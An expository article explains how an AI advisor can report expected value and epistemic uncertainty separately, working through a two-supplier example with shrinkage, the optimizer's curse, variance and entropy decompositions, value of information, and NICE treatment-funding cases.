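# Separating Epistemic Uncertainty from Expected Value in AI Decision Recommendations

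## What a recommendation under uncertainty has to convey

When an AI system (the *advisor*) compares options and recommends one to a person (the *user*), separating epistemic uncertainty from expected value means keeping two quantities apart: how good each option is likely to be on the evidence so far, and how much the advisor does not yet know about it. An advisor that combines them into a single score or tone of confidence can make an untested option look bad when it is only unknown. It can also make the option look good when its real attraction is what someone would learn by trying it.

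### How often people ask

Many people bring such choices to AI systems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. A classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives ("Should I…?"). Of those 38,000, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. The count covers only personal life, so it would exclude a company's question about which supplier to use.

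The nearest figure for choices of that sort is for how often people hand over consequential tasks, which is not quite the same as asking which option to take, though the two presumably overlap a good deal. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab designed and ran a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the lab found that people handed over tasks that affect others or are hard to undo in over half of the conversations. They did so most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

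Surveys count people rather than conversations, and they give higher figures. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adult citizens in April, 30% had at some time used AI for product recommendations, 30% for health advice and 25% for advice on a personal matter. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, and Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% ever use chatbots for medical advice. In Britain, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of people who use chatbots at least weekly turn to them at least occasionally for personal support, a category that includes help with important decisions. (Their respondents came from an online panel and are probably more at home with digital tools than the public at large.)

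An advisor can most easily merge what it expects with what it does not know when someone asks it for a decision, because that request leaves room in the reply for little more than the name of one option. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) separates prompts that ask a chatbot to make or approve a decision from prompts that ask it to lay out options without choosing. In two public collections of conversations, the first kind made up 44% and 45% of the prompts about choosing an action. In about 140,000 messages from the chat histories of 52 regular users, the odds of a request to decide rose by 24% a year within the same person, and the odds of a request for options fell by 19% a year. These users were volunteers who already used chatbots for personal questions, so they are not a sample of the public. The larger public collection also shows the fall in requests for options,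 but no overall shift towards treating the chatbot as an authority.

### Two suppliers

Suppose a buyer has to order from one of two suppliers. The buyer gains 1 unit for each order that arrives on time and nothing for a late one, and the suppliers are otherwise alike, including in price. The advisor knows from supplier A's long record that it delivers 60% of its orders on time. Supplier B is new, and the advisor thinks it is equally likely to be a poor supplier that delivers 30% on time or a good one that delivers 80%.

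The *expected value* of an option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how probable the advisor thinks each one is. An order from A has an expected value of 0.60 units. For B, the advisor averages over the two possibilities, ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.80, and gets 0.55. B's expected on-time rate is therefore 55%, even though its actual rate is either 30% or 80%.

That gap between the average and the possibilities behind it is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge and which further evidence could reduce. The advisor has a great deal of it about B and, by stipulation, none about A, although even a long real record would leave a little.

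A's deliveries are still unpredictable. Four orders in ten arrive late, and no one can predict which ones from A's record. This is *outcome variability* (also called aleatoric uncertainty), the variation in results that would remain if the odds were fully known. B has it too, because even a good B would be late with one order in five. An advisor can use the law of total variance to split the total uncertainty about an order exactly into uncertainty about the odds and outcome variability.

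The advisor's *prior* beliefs are the probabilities it works with before considering a piece of evidence, and its *posterior* beliefs are the probabilities it works with afterwards. The prior probability that B is the good supplier is 50%. If the buyer orders once from B and the goods come on time, the posterior probability is about 73%; if they come late, it is about 22%. A single order from A would not change the advisor's beliefs about A.

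The prior of 50% would in practice come from what the advisor knows about new suppliers in general, and another advisor might reasonably choose a different one. The choice matters because B's expected rate equals A's 60% once the probability that B is good reaches 60%. An advisor that started with a prior slightly above that would recommend B even for a single order. If the advisor reports only which supplier ranked first, the user cannot tell how much the recommendation depends on the prior.

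The last term is the *horizon*, the number of later decisions that can use what is learned now. A buyer who will only ever place one order has a horizon of zero. A buyer who will place ten orders, and who sees each one arrive before placing the next, has a horizon of nine when placing the first. If the buyer places all ten at once, the horizon is zero, because the buyer learns about B too late to act on it.

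### Two ways to get B wrong

Suppose the advisor tells the buyer, "B is risky, avoid it." For a single order, avoiding B is right because A has the higher expected value, but "risky" is a poor reason. If it means that the order may well arrive late, the two suppliers hardly differ, since the chance of a late delivery is 40% with A and 45% with B. If it means that nobody knows how good B is, that is true, but B's 55% chance of delivering on time already accounts for the possibility that B is the poor supplier, so this uncertainty is not an additional reason to avoid B for a single order.

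The buyer cannot tell from the warning that B has an even chance of being 20 percentage points better than A. Compare B with a supplier that has a long record of delivering exactly 55% of orders on time. The two have the same expected value, and for a single order both are worse than A by the same margin. But the buyer has no reason ever to try the supplier with the 55% record, because A is better and the buyer would learn nothing new. B might turn out to be the best supplier available, yet "Avoid it" gives the buyer the same advice about both. The warning also tends to persist, because a buyer who never orders from B never gets the evidence that could correct the estimate.

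The opposite mistake is to tell the buyer that "B scores highest". This can happen when the score includes an *exploration bonus*, which programs that make repeated choices often add to a little-known option's estimated value so that they will try it and learn from the result. Any bonus for B above 5 percentage points puts B ahead of A. The bonus may be sensible for a program with many choices ahead of it, but the score misleads a buyer, because most people would take a higher score to mean a better supplier, and B's expected value is lower. A buyer with a single order who follows the score gives up 0.05 units on average in exchange for knowledge they will never use.

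Both mistakes can occur in advice that contains no numbers. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, by a finance professor, describes a hypothetical 63-year-old retiree who asks a chatbot when to start drawing her public pension. In a calm, well-organized answer, the chatbot tells her to claim now. The answer may be fine, but it may also overlook that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which can reverse the calculation. The confident tone implies both that claiming now is the better option on the facts given and that no missing fact would change the answer. The first claim might be sound while the second is false, and a single question about the spouse would have exposed the problem.

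### One order or ten

A is the right choice for a single order, but trying B can be right when the buyer will place ten orders one after another. The expected rates, 60% for A and 55% for B, are the same in both cases, as are the advisor's other beliefs about the suppliers. Roughly, a buyer who tries B and is disappointed can go back to A, while a buyer who finds that B is good benefits on all the remaining orders. The exact comparison depends on the value of information, which is how much better the user's decisions are expected to be if the user learns something first.

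This is why no single ranking of the suppliers suits every buyer. A ranking by expected value puts A first, which is correct for one order but can mislead over ten. A ranking that includes a bonus for learning can put B first, which is wrong for one order but can be correct over ten. Choosing a better bonus doesn't fix this as long as the advisor applies the same one to buyers with different horizons.

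An advisor can report expected value and epistemic uncertainty separately and still recommend one option, which may be all that most users want. If the advisor knows that the buyer needs a single order, the buyer seems to lose nothing by hearing only "order from A". But an advisor seldom knows enough about the user to rely on the short answer. It may not know how many orders will follow. The buyer may also have evidence the advisor lacks, such as a report from one of B's other customers, and cannot combine it with the advice if told only "order from A".

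So the recommendation has to include more than a supplier's name. The buyer also needs to know each supplier's expected rate, that the figure for B is an average of two very different possibilities which a few orders would help to tell apart, and which horizon the advisor assumed. A buyer whose situation differs from the one the advisor had in mind can then see that the advice may not apply.

### Where the methods come from

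Four fields, developed for different purposes, supply the tools for this. *Decision analysis* is the formal study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named it in 1966, but it builds on Frank Ramsey's 1931 treatment of probability as a person's degree of belief and on the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage worked out in the 1940s and early 1950s. Utility is the worth of an outcome to the person choosing, and under the theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. For the buyer, who gains 1 unit per punctual order, expected utility is the same as expected value. Decision analysis also includes a method to estimate how much a piece of information is worth before anyone has obtained it.

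The exploration bonus comes from research in statistics and computer science on *exploration algorithms*, which are programs that must choose repeatedly while they are still learning what each option is worth. Such a program uses its scores only to make its own choices, so it doesn't matter whether they would mislead a reader. The second mistake about B happens when a designer shows such a score to a user as advice.

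In *research on uncertainty displays*, psychologists and chart designers show people the same uncertain quantity as a range, a probability, a picture or a phrase, and record what people understand and then choose. An advisor can compute both quantities correctly and still fail to convey them if the buyer reads "between 30% and 80%" as a polite way of saying that B is bad.

*Evaluation* means judging whether the advice was good, which a single outcome cannot establish. Suppose the advisor recommends A for one order, with a 40% probability that the goods arrive late. Whether they arrive late or on time does not show whether the advice was right. Evaluators therefore need many cases, and they need to check separately whether the advisor's stated probabilities match how often things happen and whether the people it advises make better decisions.

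## Computing the expected value and the epistemic uncertainty

An advisor can compute both quantities from its beliefs about an option, expressed as a list of possible values with a probability for each. The expected value is the average of these values, weighted by probability, and the epistemic uncertainty is how far the values typically lie from that average. Supplier B has two equally likely values, 30% and 80%, so its expected value is 55% and its epistemic uncertainty is 25 percentage points.

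The advisor can report these two numbers separately, but it must update them together. Suppose the buyer orders once from B and the goods come on time. The posterior probability that B is good is then 73%, so B's expected rate rises from 55% to 66% and the standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) falls from 25 percentage points to 22. If the goods come late, the expected rate falls to 41% and the standard deviation to 21 points. An advisor that took its expected rates from one model and its uncertainty from an unrelated one could report two numbers that are inconsistent with any single set of beliefs.

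### Shrinkage towards the prior

B's one order so far arrived on time, but the advisor expects only 66% of its later orders to do so. The advisor has adjusted the observed rate (100%) towards the rate it expected beforehand (55%). Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, and it is stronger when there is less evidence.

The textbook case uses values on a continuous scale. Suppose the true values of some kind of option follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which serves as the prior. An advisor measures two such options, C and D. C's measured value is 2, but the measurement is crude and has a typical error (again a standard deviation) of 2. D's measured value is 1, with a typical error of 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve too, Bayes' rule gives

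estimate = prior mean + w × (measured value − prior mean), where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For C, w is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.4. For D, w is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8. C's estimate is half of D's, even though C measured twice as good, because most of C's high reading is probably error.

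The same calculation also gives the advisor's remaining uncertainty about each option. The remaining variance is w times the error variance, so the standard deviation is 0.89 around C's estimate and 0.45 around D's. There is still about a 34% chance that C is the better option, which a user told only that D ranks first would be unlikely to guess.

Shrinkage can raise the estimate for a little-known option as well as lower it. If C had measured −2, its estimate would have been −0.4. If options of this kind were worth 1 on average instead of 0, the estimates would be 1.2 for C and 1.0 for D. A little-known option from a strong group can therefore deserve a higher estimate than a well-known one with an average result.

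### The optimizer's curse

An advisor that skips shrinkage and recommends the option with the highest measured value will overestimate that option's value on average. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0 and the advisor measures each with a standard error of 1. Each measurement is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so a user who follows the recommendation expects 1.54 on average and gets 0. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook passage that gives the average disappointment as 0.85 with three options and around 2 with thirty.

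James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in 2006. It weakens when some options are better than others, though less quickly than they first reported. Their correction to that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options measured with an error of 1. When the true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and the option that looks best is the best 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

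*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) treats the curse as an error in the forecast rather than the choice, since the optimizer may choose well and still overestimate what the choice will bring. This is right when the advisor has measured every option equally well and holds the same prior for each, because shrinkage then pulls all the estimates toward the prior mean by the same fraction and keeps their order. When the quality of the evidence differs, as with C and D, the curse can also lead to a bad choice.

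A reader's comment under Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and its label is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who goes by the labels would pick the box marked 60 and get 45 coins, five fewer than in the box marked 50.

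How much this matters depends on what the advisor is used for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on the analysis of randomized experiments, shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. Someone who only has to pick the best option needs a correct ranking, while someone who also has to justify the choice needs an accurate estimate of that option's value. Users of an advisor generally want both the ranking and the estimate.

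Shrinkage removes the curse by computing the average true value of all the options that could have produced a given measurement. The advisor needs this average because it knows the measurement but not the true value. An unbiased measurement doesn't provide it, since unbiasedness means only that repeated measurements of the same option average out at its true value. For C, the average true value is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 however many rivals C beat, provided that the prior is right and the errors are independent, because the rivals' measurements contain no further information about C.

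### Deducting for thin evidence twice

If that is correct, an advisor that shrinks C's 2 to 0.4 and then subtracts a bit more "because we hardly know C" counts the thin evidence twice, since that evidence is the whole reason 2 became 0.4. Likewise, an advisor that cuts B's 55% to 50% for lack of data states an average that does not follow from its own beliefs.

These calculations depend on the prior, which is often a guess. Several readers of Muehlhauser's post raised this objection, and one added that the remedy might at worst hide old mistakes. But doubt about the prior for B is no reason to lower B's expected rate if the doubt is equal in both directions. Suppose the advisor has heard two equally credible accounts, one that 30% of new suppliers are good and another that 70% are. The average is still 50%, so B's expected rate is still 55%, and the standard deviation is still 25 points.

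Suppose the doubt does lean one way, and the advisor thinks the share of good suppliers is equally likely to be 30% or 50%. The average is 40%, so B's expected rate falls to 50%. A deduction for ignorance would have the same effect, but here the advisor has changed its belief about new suppliers. It can tell the buyer so, and the buyer can disagree.

Doubt about how widely true values vary causes more trouble. Take the ten worthless options again, and suppose the advisor wrongly assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 1. It then halves every measurement, and the best-looking option still seems to be worth 0.77. A second deduction would happen to help here, but if true values really do vary that much, halving is exactly right and a further deduction makes the estimates too low. The ranking of C and D also depends on the assumed standard deviation, and no fixed deduction can be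 right for both a prior standard deviation of 1 and one of 2. At 2, C's estimate is 1.0 and D's is 0.94, which puts C narrowly ahead instead of D (the switch comes at about 1.87).

Sometimes the options show which prior is closer to the truth. In the coin example, the nine unreliable labels average 48.6 and vary about as much as they would from the dice alone. That suggests the boxes hardly differ, so the sensible estimate for the one marked 60 is about 49, just under the certain 50. A *hierarchical model* does this systematically by estimating the prior from all the options while estimating the value of each. Gelman calls this a remedy and notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and his own 2007 paper both used it.

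Nine boxes are a small basis for such an estimate. A company with a long record of experiments is much better placed to make one. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested a hierarchical method in simulations and on real experiments at Meta. They found less bias than with existing methods, even when the data substantially violated the model's assumptions. This is some evidence that shrinkage doesn't need a perfect prior, but it offers little help to a buyer facing one new supplier in an unfamiliar trade.

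So the claim about double counting still seems to hold when the prior is doubtful, but the advisor has to address that doubt in the prior itself, by changing it, estimating it from more cases, or showing the answer under several priors. Showing several priors is easy for B, because each 10-point increase in the probability that B is good raises its expected rate by 5 points. No estimate can settle whether a user may dislike unknown odds for their own sake, because that is a question about preferences.

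### Splitting the variance of one order

The buyer cares about actual deliveries as well as long-run rates. Let Y be 1 if an order arrives on time and 0 if it is late, and let θ be the supplier's true on-time rate. The variance of Y, which is its average squared distance from its mean, equals p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the order arrives on time. The variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for an order from A and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for an order from B.

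To see what B's figure consists of, split the distance between the outcome and the mean into two steps:

Y − 0.55 = (Y − θ) + (θ − 0.55)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (Y − θ)², (θ − 0.55)² and a cross term, 2 × (Y − θ) × (θ − 0.55). For any given rate θ, outcomes fall above and below θ in such a way that Y − θ averages zero, so the cross term averages zero too. What remains is the law of total variance:

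Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

E is an average over the advisor's beliefs, and the bar means "if θ were known". E[Var(Y | θ)] is the outcome variability. An order has a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 if B is poor and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 if B is good. The average of the two is 0.185. Var(E[Y | θ]) is the epistemic part. Both possible rates lie 0.25 from the mean, so this part equals 0.25² = 0.0625. The two parts add up to B's total variance of 0.2475. For A, the whole variance of 0.24 is outcome variability.

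A single confidence figure based on total variance would therefore make the suppliers look nearly the same, at 0.24 for A and 0.2475 for B. Yet the buyer could eliminate about a quarter of the variance for B by learning more about that supplier, and could learn nothing useful about A. The supplier with a long record of delivering exactly 55% on time has the same total variance as B, but none of it is epistemic.

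That quarter, the epistemic part divided by the total (0.0625 ÷ 0.2475 = 0.2525), is also the weight w that the advisor should give to the first order from B. If the order is on time, the expected rate moves by 0.2525 × (1 − 0.55), from 55% to 66%. If it is late, the rate moves by 0.2525 × (0 − 0.55), to 41%. This is the formula used for C and D, with outcome variability in place of measurement error. For A the weight is zero, so one late delivery should not change the advisor's estimate. An advisor that gets the split wrong will give new outcomes the wrong weight, and its next estimate will be off.

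### The entropy version

Machine-learning researchers more often split *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, entropy equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes the standard method for splitting uncertainty into two parts, given a group of models that each make a prediction. Total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction. Outcome variability is the average entropy of their individual predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, and it is large when the models disagree. Treating "B is poor" and "B is good" as two such models gives the figures below.

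| One order | Total | Outcome variability | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, variance | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B, variance | 0.2475 | 0.185 | 0.0625 |
| A, entropy in bits | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| B, entropy in bits | 0.993 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The epistemic part is 25% of B's total uncertainty by variance and 19% by entropy, even though both figures describe the same beliefs. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, prove that the two splits are the same law of total variance under different ways of scoring a prediction's errors. They also explain that the figures can differ because epistemic variance depends only on how far apart the possible rates are, whereas epistemic entropy also depends on where they lie between 0% and 100%. A supplier that delivers either 45% or 95% on time has the same epistemic variance as B, 0.0625, but a higher epistemic entropy, 0.242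 bits. A user who compares "epistemic uncertainty" from two advisors needs to know that both used the same measure.

An advisor that has to estimate these parts from real models faces worse problems. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* cites studies in which the two parts rise and fall together so closely that it is doubtful whether they measure different things. It cites other studies which found that the epistemic part can shrink as models get larger, even though the gaps in their training data remain.

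*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a reason to distrust disagreement between separately trained networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that in one training regime the networks converge on the same answer, so their disagreement goes to zero, while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. In an experiment, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude. In another regime, the disagreement mostly reflects each network's random starting values. So if several models agree that B will deliver 55% on time, they may agree because they learned in the same way, and their agreement is weak evidence that anyone knows much about B.

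### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the problem starts earlier, with the use of two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for more than two concepts. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the noise in a model's training data, the noise in its evaluation data, the average entropy in the recipe above, and the uncertainty the model would still have after unlimited data.

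In the supplier example, three numbers could be called B's "aleatoric uncertainty": the true variance of an order, the advisor's average variance, and the variance the advisor would settle on after unlimited orders. These can differ even when B's real rate is on the advisor's list. If B is the poor supplier, the first and third are both 0.21, but the advisor's average is 0.185. If B's real rate is instead 10%, which is not on the list, all three differ. The true variance is then 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, while the advisor's formula still gives 0.185. After unlimited orders, an advisor that considers only 30% and 80% would become certain of 30% and put the variance at 0.21.

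Bickford Smith and colleagues also object that the epistemic part is only an estimate of what more data would remove. If B turns out to be good, the variance of the next order falls from 0.2475 to 0.16, a drop of 0.0875. If B is poor, the drop is 0.0375. The advisor's 0.0625 is the average of the two, so it is a good estimate only if the even odds are justified. They tested the entropy version on very simple problems, including one where a model learned the bias of a fair coin by exact Bayesian updating. With few tosses, the model's estimate of how far its uncertainty would eventually fall could be well off, and the error faded as the number of tosses approached 1,000. This is a problem because users most need the figure when there is little data.

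Their alternative is to define uncertainty relative to a decision. A loss function specifies how bad each action is given what turns out to be true, and the uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action achieves under current beliefs. If the task is to predict Y for an order from B and the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is 0.55 and its expected loss is 0.2475, which is the variance. If the task is to state a probability and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the best action is to state one's honest belief, and the expected loss is the entropy. If the task is to choose a supplier and a late order has a loss of 1, the best action is to order from A and the uncertainty is 0.40.

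The reducible part is then how much we expect some specified new data to lower the expected loss. For predicting B's deliveries with squared error, one order is expected to lower it by 0.0158, about a quarter of the 0.0625, and unlimited orders would remove all 0.0625. These are expectations, and an individual result can increase the uncertainty, as a late delivery would for an advisor that was 90% sure B was good. For the choice between suppliers, the reducible part is the value of information.

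Suppose a third supplier delivers either 8% or 58% of its orders on time, with equal probability. Its epistemic variance is 0.0625, the same as B's, so by the variance split the two are equally worth investigating. But even at its best the third supplier is worse than A, so nothing learned about it would change the buyer's choice. By the loss-based definition, only B is worth investigating for a buyer who has to choose.

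The drawback is that the advisor must know the decision, including how much a late order costs, and it often doesn't. The variance split needs only the advisor's beliefs, so it can serve users whose decisions differ. Some researchers also still defend the older distinction. Alamri and colleagues quote a 2026 paper in which Sale and co-authors attribute the distinction's alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks. The case where B really delivers 10% fits that defence fairly well, since the gap between 0.09 and 0.21 comes from a list of possibilities that omits the true one.

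Neither approach lets an advisor detect that kind of error using only its own model. Alamri and colleagues add a term, *grounding*, for the gap between the averaged prediction and reality. With squared error and a real rate of 10%, it is (0.55 − 0.10)² = 0.2025, more than three times the epistemic part the advisor would report. Computing it requires evidence from outside the model, which is why Bickford Smith and colleagues insist that a model's own uncertainty doesn't prove the model deserves trust.

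### What counts as reducible

If the reducible part is defined by specified new data, it depends on which data the user can get. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that experiments can reduce, so the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on which experiments are available. For example, someone who could measure a coin's exact motion would predict the toss better than by guessing, even though a coin toss is the usual example of pure chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise treats the boundary as the analyst's decision about where to stop refining.

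Even A's variance of 0.24 could be partly epistemic, depending on what the buyer can find out. Suppose A delivers on time 90% of the time in good weather and 30% in bad, and the weather is good half the time. The overall rate is still 60% and the total variance is still 0.24. A buyer without a forecast has to treat all of that variance as chance, but a buyer with a reliable forecast can eliminate 0.09 of it before ordering, leaving 0.15 to chance.

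Conversely, uncertainty that plainly comes from a lack of knowledge can remain after any amount of data of the wrong kind. In Young's proof of this, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from a region where the labels are fair coin flips, whatever the bit is. The question is about another region, where the label equals the bit. More training examples leave the answer as uncertain as before, but a single observation from the other region would reveal it. The uncertainty is entirely epistemic by the usual entropy measure, but not epistemic at all by the usual definition, which counts only uncertainty that more training data would remove.

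B could easily put a buyer in this position. Suppose the advisor can look up only a page of testimonials, which B would fill with praise whether it was good or poor. Reading a thousand more testimonials would not reduce the epistemic uncertainty of 0.0625, but one trial order is expected to reduce it by a quarter. "More research would help" is therefore incomplete advice, and the advisor should name the evidence that would help.

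That evidence may also come from the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discuss a 2024 method by Hou and co-authors that measures how much a language model's uncertainty falls when someone clarifies an ambiguous question. Hou and co-authors called this uncertainty aleatoric because it comes from the input, although asking a question would remove it. For an advisor, asking the buyer how many orders will follow is an experiment that takes little effort.

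Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that someone has to think of a source of uncertainty before anyone can measure it. The chatbot that told the 63-year-old to claim her pension could have computed how much it would help to ask about her spouse's health, but only if it had first identified the spouse as a source of uncertainty.

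## Computing the value of information

The value of asking about the spouse's health is how much the retiree can expect the answer to improve her decision, and the same holds for a trial order with B. Decision analysts calculate two versions of this value. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the expected improvement from learning the truth before choosing. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the expected improvement from one specified, imperfect piece of evidence. The standard sources are Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966).

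Let U(a, θ) be what the user gains from option a when the truth is θ, and let y be the evidence. Then

EVPI = E[max over a of U(a, θ)] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)]

EVSI = E[max over a of E[U(a, θ) | y]] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)]

Both formulas subtract the expected value of the best option given current beliefs. For the buyer, that option is A, with an expected value of 0.60. The term before the minus sign is the value of the best option after each possible finding, averaged over the findings.

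Suppose the buyer could learn B's true rate before ordering. If B is poor, the buyer orders from A and expects 0.60. If B is good, the buyer orders from B and expects 0.80. The average is 0.70, so the EVPI is 0.10 per order. No information about B is worth more than that, so a buyer with ten orders to place can turn down any investigation of B that costs more than 1 unit. To decide whether a cheaper investigation is worth buying, the buyer needs its EVSI, which depends on the investigation's quality.

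### One trial order

A trial order with B arrives on time with probability 0.55. B's expected rate then rises to 0.664, and the buyer stays with B. With probability 0.45 the order is late, B's expected rate falls to 0.411, and the buyer goes back to A. The expected result of each later order is

0.55 × 0.664 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.635

which is 0.035 more than the buyer would get from A without the trial.

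This gain comes entirely from the freedom to switch. A buyer who stayed with B whatever happened would expect 0.55 × 0.664 + 0.45 × 0.411 = 0.55, the same as before the trial. Posterior beliefs average to the prior, so evidence cannot raise the expected value of a fixed choice. Free evidence also cannot make a buyer who reasons correctly worse off on average, because that buyer can ignore it, though real people sometimes decide worse when they know more.

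The buyer loses 0.05 on the trial by ordering from B, worth 0.55, instead of A, worth 0.60. It takes two later orders to recover this loss.

| Orders in total | All from A | Try B once, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.185 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.265 |

The figure for ten orders, 0.55 + 9 × 0.635 = 6.265, understates the value of trying B because it assumes that the buyer commits after the first order and learns nothing from later ones. A buyer who keeps tracking B's deliveries, and drops B once the late ones outnumber the punctual ones (a little sooner towards the end), can expect about 6.463.

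### What the result depends on

The number of later orders matters most here, because the 0.05 is lost once and the 0.035 is gained on every later order. The buyer could get the same evidence without giving up an order from A by phoning another of B's customers and asking whether their last order came on time. That report is worth 0.035 even to someone who will order only once. If the reports are honest and independent, two are worth 0.051 and three are worth 0.057, so each further call adds less.

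The choice also has to be reversible. If B accepts only customers who sign up for all ten orders, the comparison is 5.5 for B against 6.0 for A, and the buyer should stay with A. If the buyer can leave B but A charges a fee to take them back, a buyer who follows "try once, then commit" pays that fee 45% of the time, and the strategy stops being worthwhile when the fee reaches about 0.59 units.

Finally, information has value only if some possible finding would change the choice. No finding about the supplier that delivers either 8% or 58% on time would do that, so its EVPI is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, although it is as uncertain as B. Resolving uncertainty about a very good option can also be worth nothing. If a supplier delivers either 62% or 98% on time, with equal probability, its standard deviation is 18 points, but the buyer should order from it in either case. Perfect information would leave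 the expected result at 0.80.

By the same test, a single order from B can change the choice only if the prior probability that B is good is between 36% and 84%. Below that range, even a punctual order leaves B behind A, and above it, even a late one leaves B ahead. Models of technology adoption have the same structure. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes one by McCardle, in which a decision-maker adopts a technology above an upper threshold of expected benefit, rejects it below a lower one, and pays for more information in between.

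A calculated value of zero is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026), which covers research on better ways to run clinical trials, assigns no value to further study of a method once the whole confidence interval for its effect lies on the favourable side. It adds that more research may still be worthwhile, because the real uncertainty may be wider than the interval suggests. The same problem applies to the supplier with rates of 8% or 58%. If the advisor allowed a 4% chance that this supplier delivers 85%, learning the truth would be worth 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 per order instead of nothing.

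### Adopting a treatment and paying for research on it

Health services face the buyer's problem with more at stake, and health economists have long separated the decision about which treatment to adopt from the decision about whether to pay for more research. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Whether to pay for more research depends on what the research would be worth. A significance test merges the two decisions, because a treatment can fail it either because it does little good or because it was studied in too few patients.

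Some decisions by NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to fund, already separate whether to use a treatment from whether to research it further. In 2004 it recommended the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel for certain heart patients for up to 12 months, along with research into how long treatment should last. In 2010 it declined to recommend omalizumab for severe asthma in children aged 6 to 11, but still recommended a trial.

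However, the first decision can make the second impossible to carry out. The buyer learns about B by ordering from it, whereas a health service often stops learning about a treatment after adopting it. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* calls early adoption a "research killer". Doctors become reluctant to withhold an approved treatment from randomly chosen patients, and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for a trial.

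*Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) gives NICE four possible decisions instead of two: approve, approve with research, reject, or approve "only in research", meaning patients can have the treatment only as part of a study. A treatment with good expected value can receive any of the four. The choice depends on what the research is worth, whether it could continue after approval, and which costs the health service could never recover.

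One of their cases is enhanced external counterpulsation, a non-invasive procedure for chronic angina. It costs £4,744 per patient and adds about 0.245 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years in full health), which is £19,391 per QALY. This is just under the threshold of £20,000, which represents the spending that would otherwise have produced one QALY for other patients. After subtracting the health those other patients lose, the net gain is 0.0074 QALYs per patient, or less than three days in full health.

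By expected value alone, the health service should approve the procedure. But most of the cost comes at the start, and the gains take 14 years to make up for it. Trial evidence showed an improvement in quality of life at 12 months, and for later years the analysts had to ask clinicians how long they thought the effect would last. A patient with stable angina can also start treatment later, while the health service cannot get back what it has spent on treating patients and buying machines. Claxton and colleagues present this as a case where "only in research" might be better than approval, even though the expected value is positive. (NICE never ruled on the procedure.)

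They also show that, to win approval, a manufacturer would have to charge less than the price at which its treatment just becomes cost-effective. The lower price compensates the health service for research that approval would prevent and for money it might regret spending. It leaves the treatment's expected benefit unchanged, so it doesn't count ignorance twice, unlike the deduction for thin evidence.

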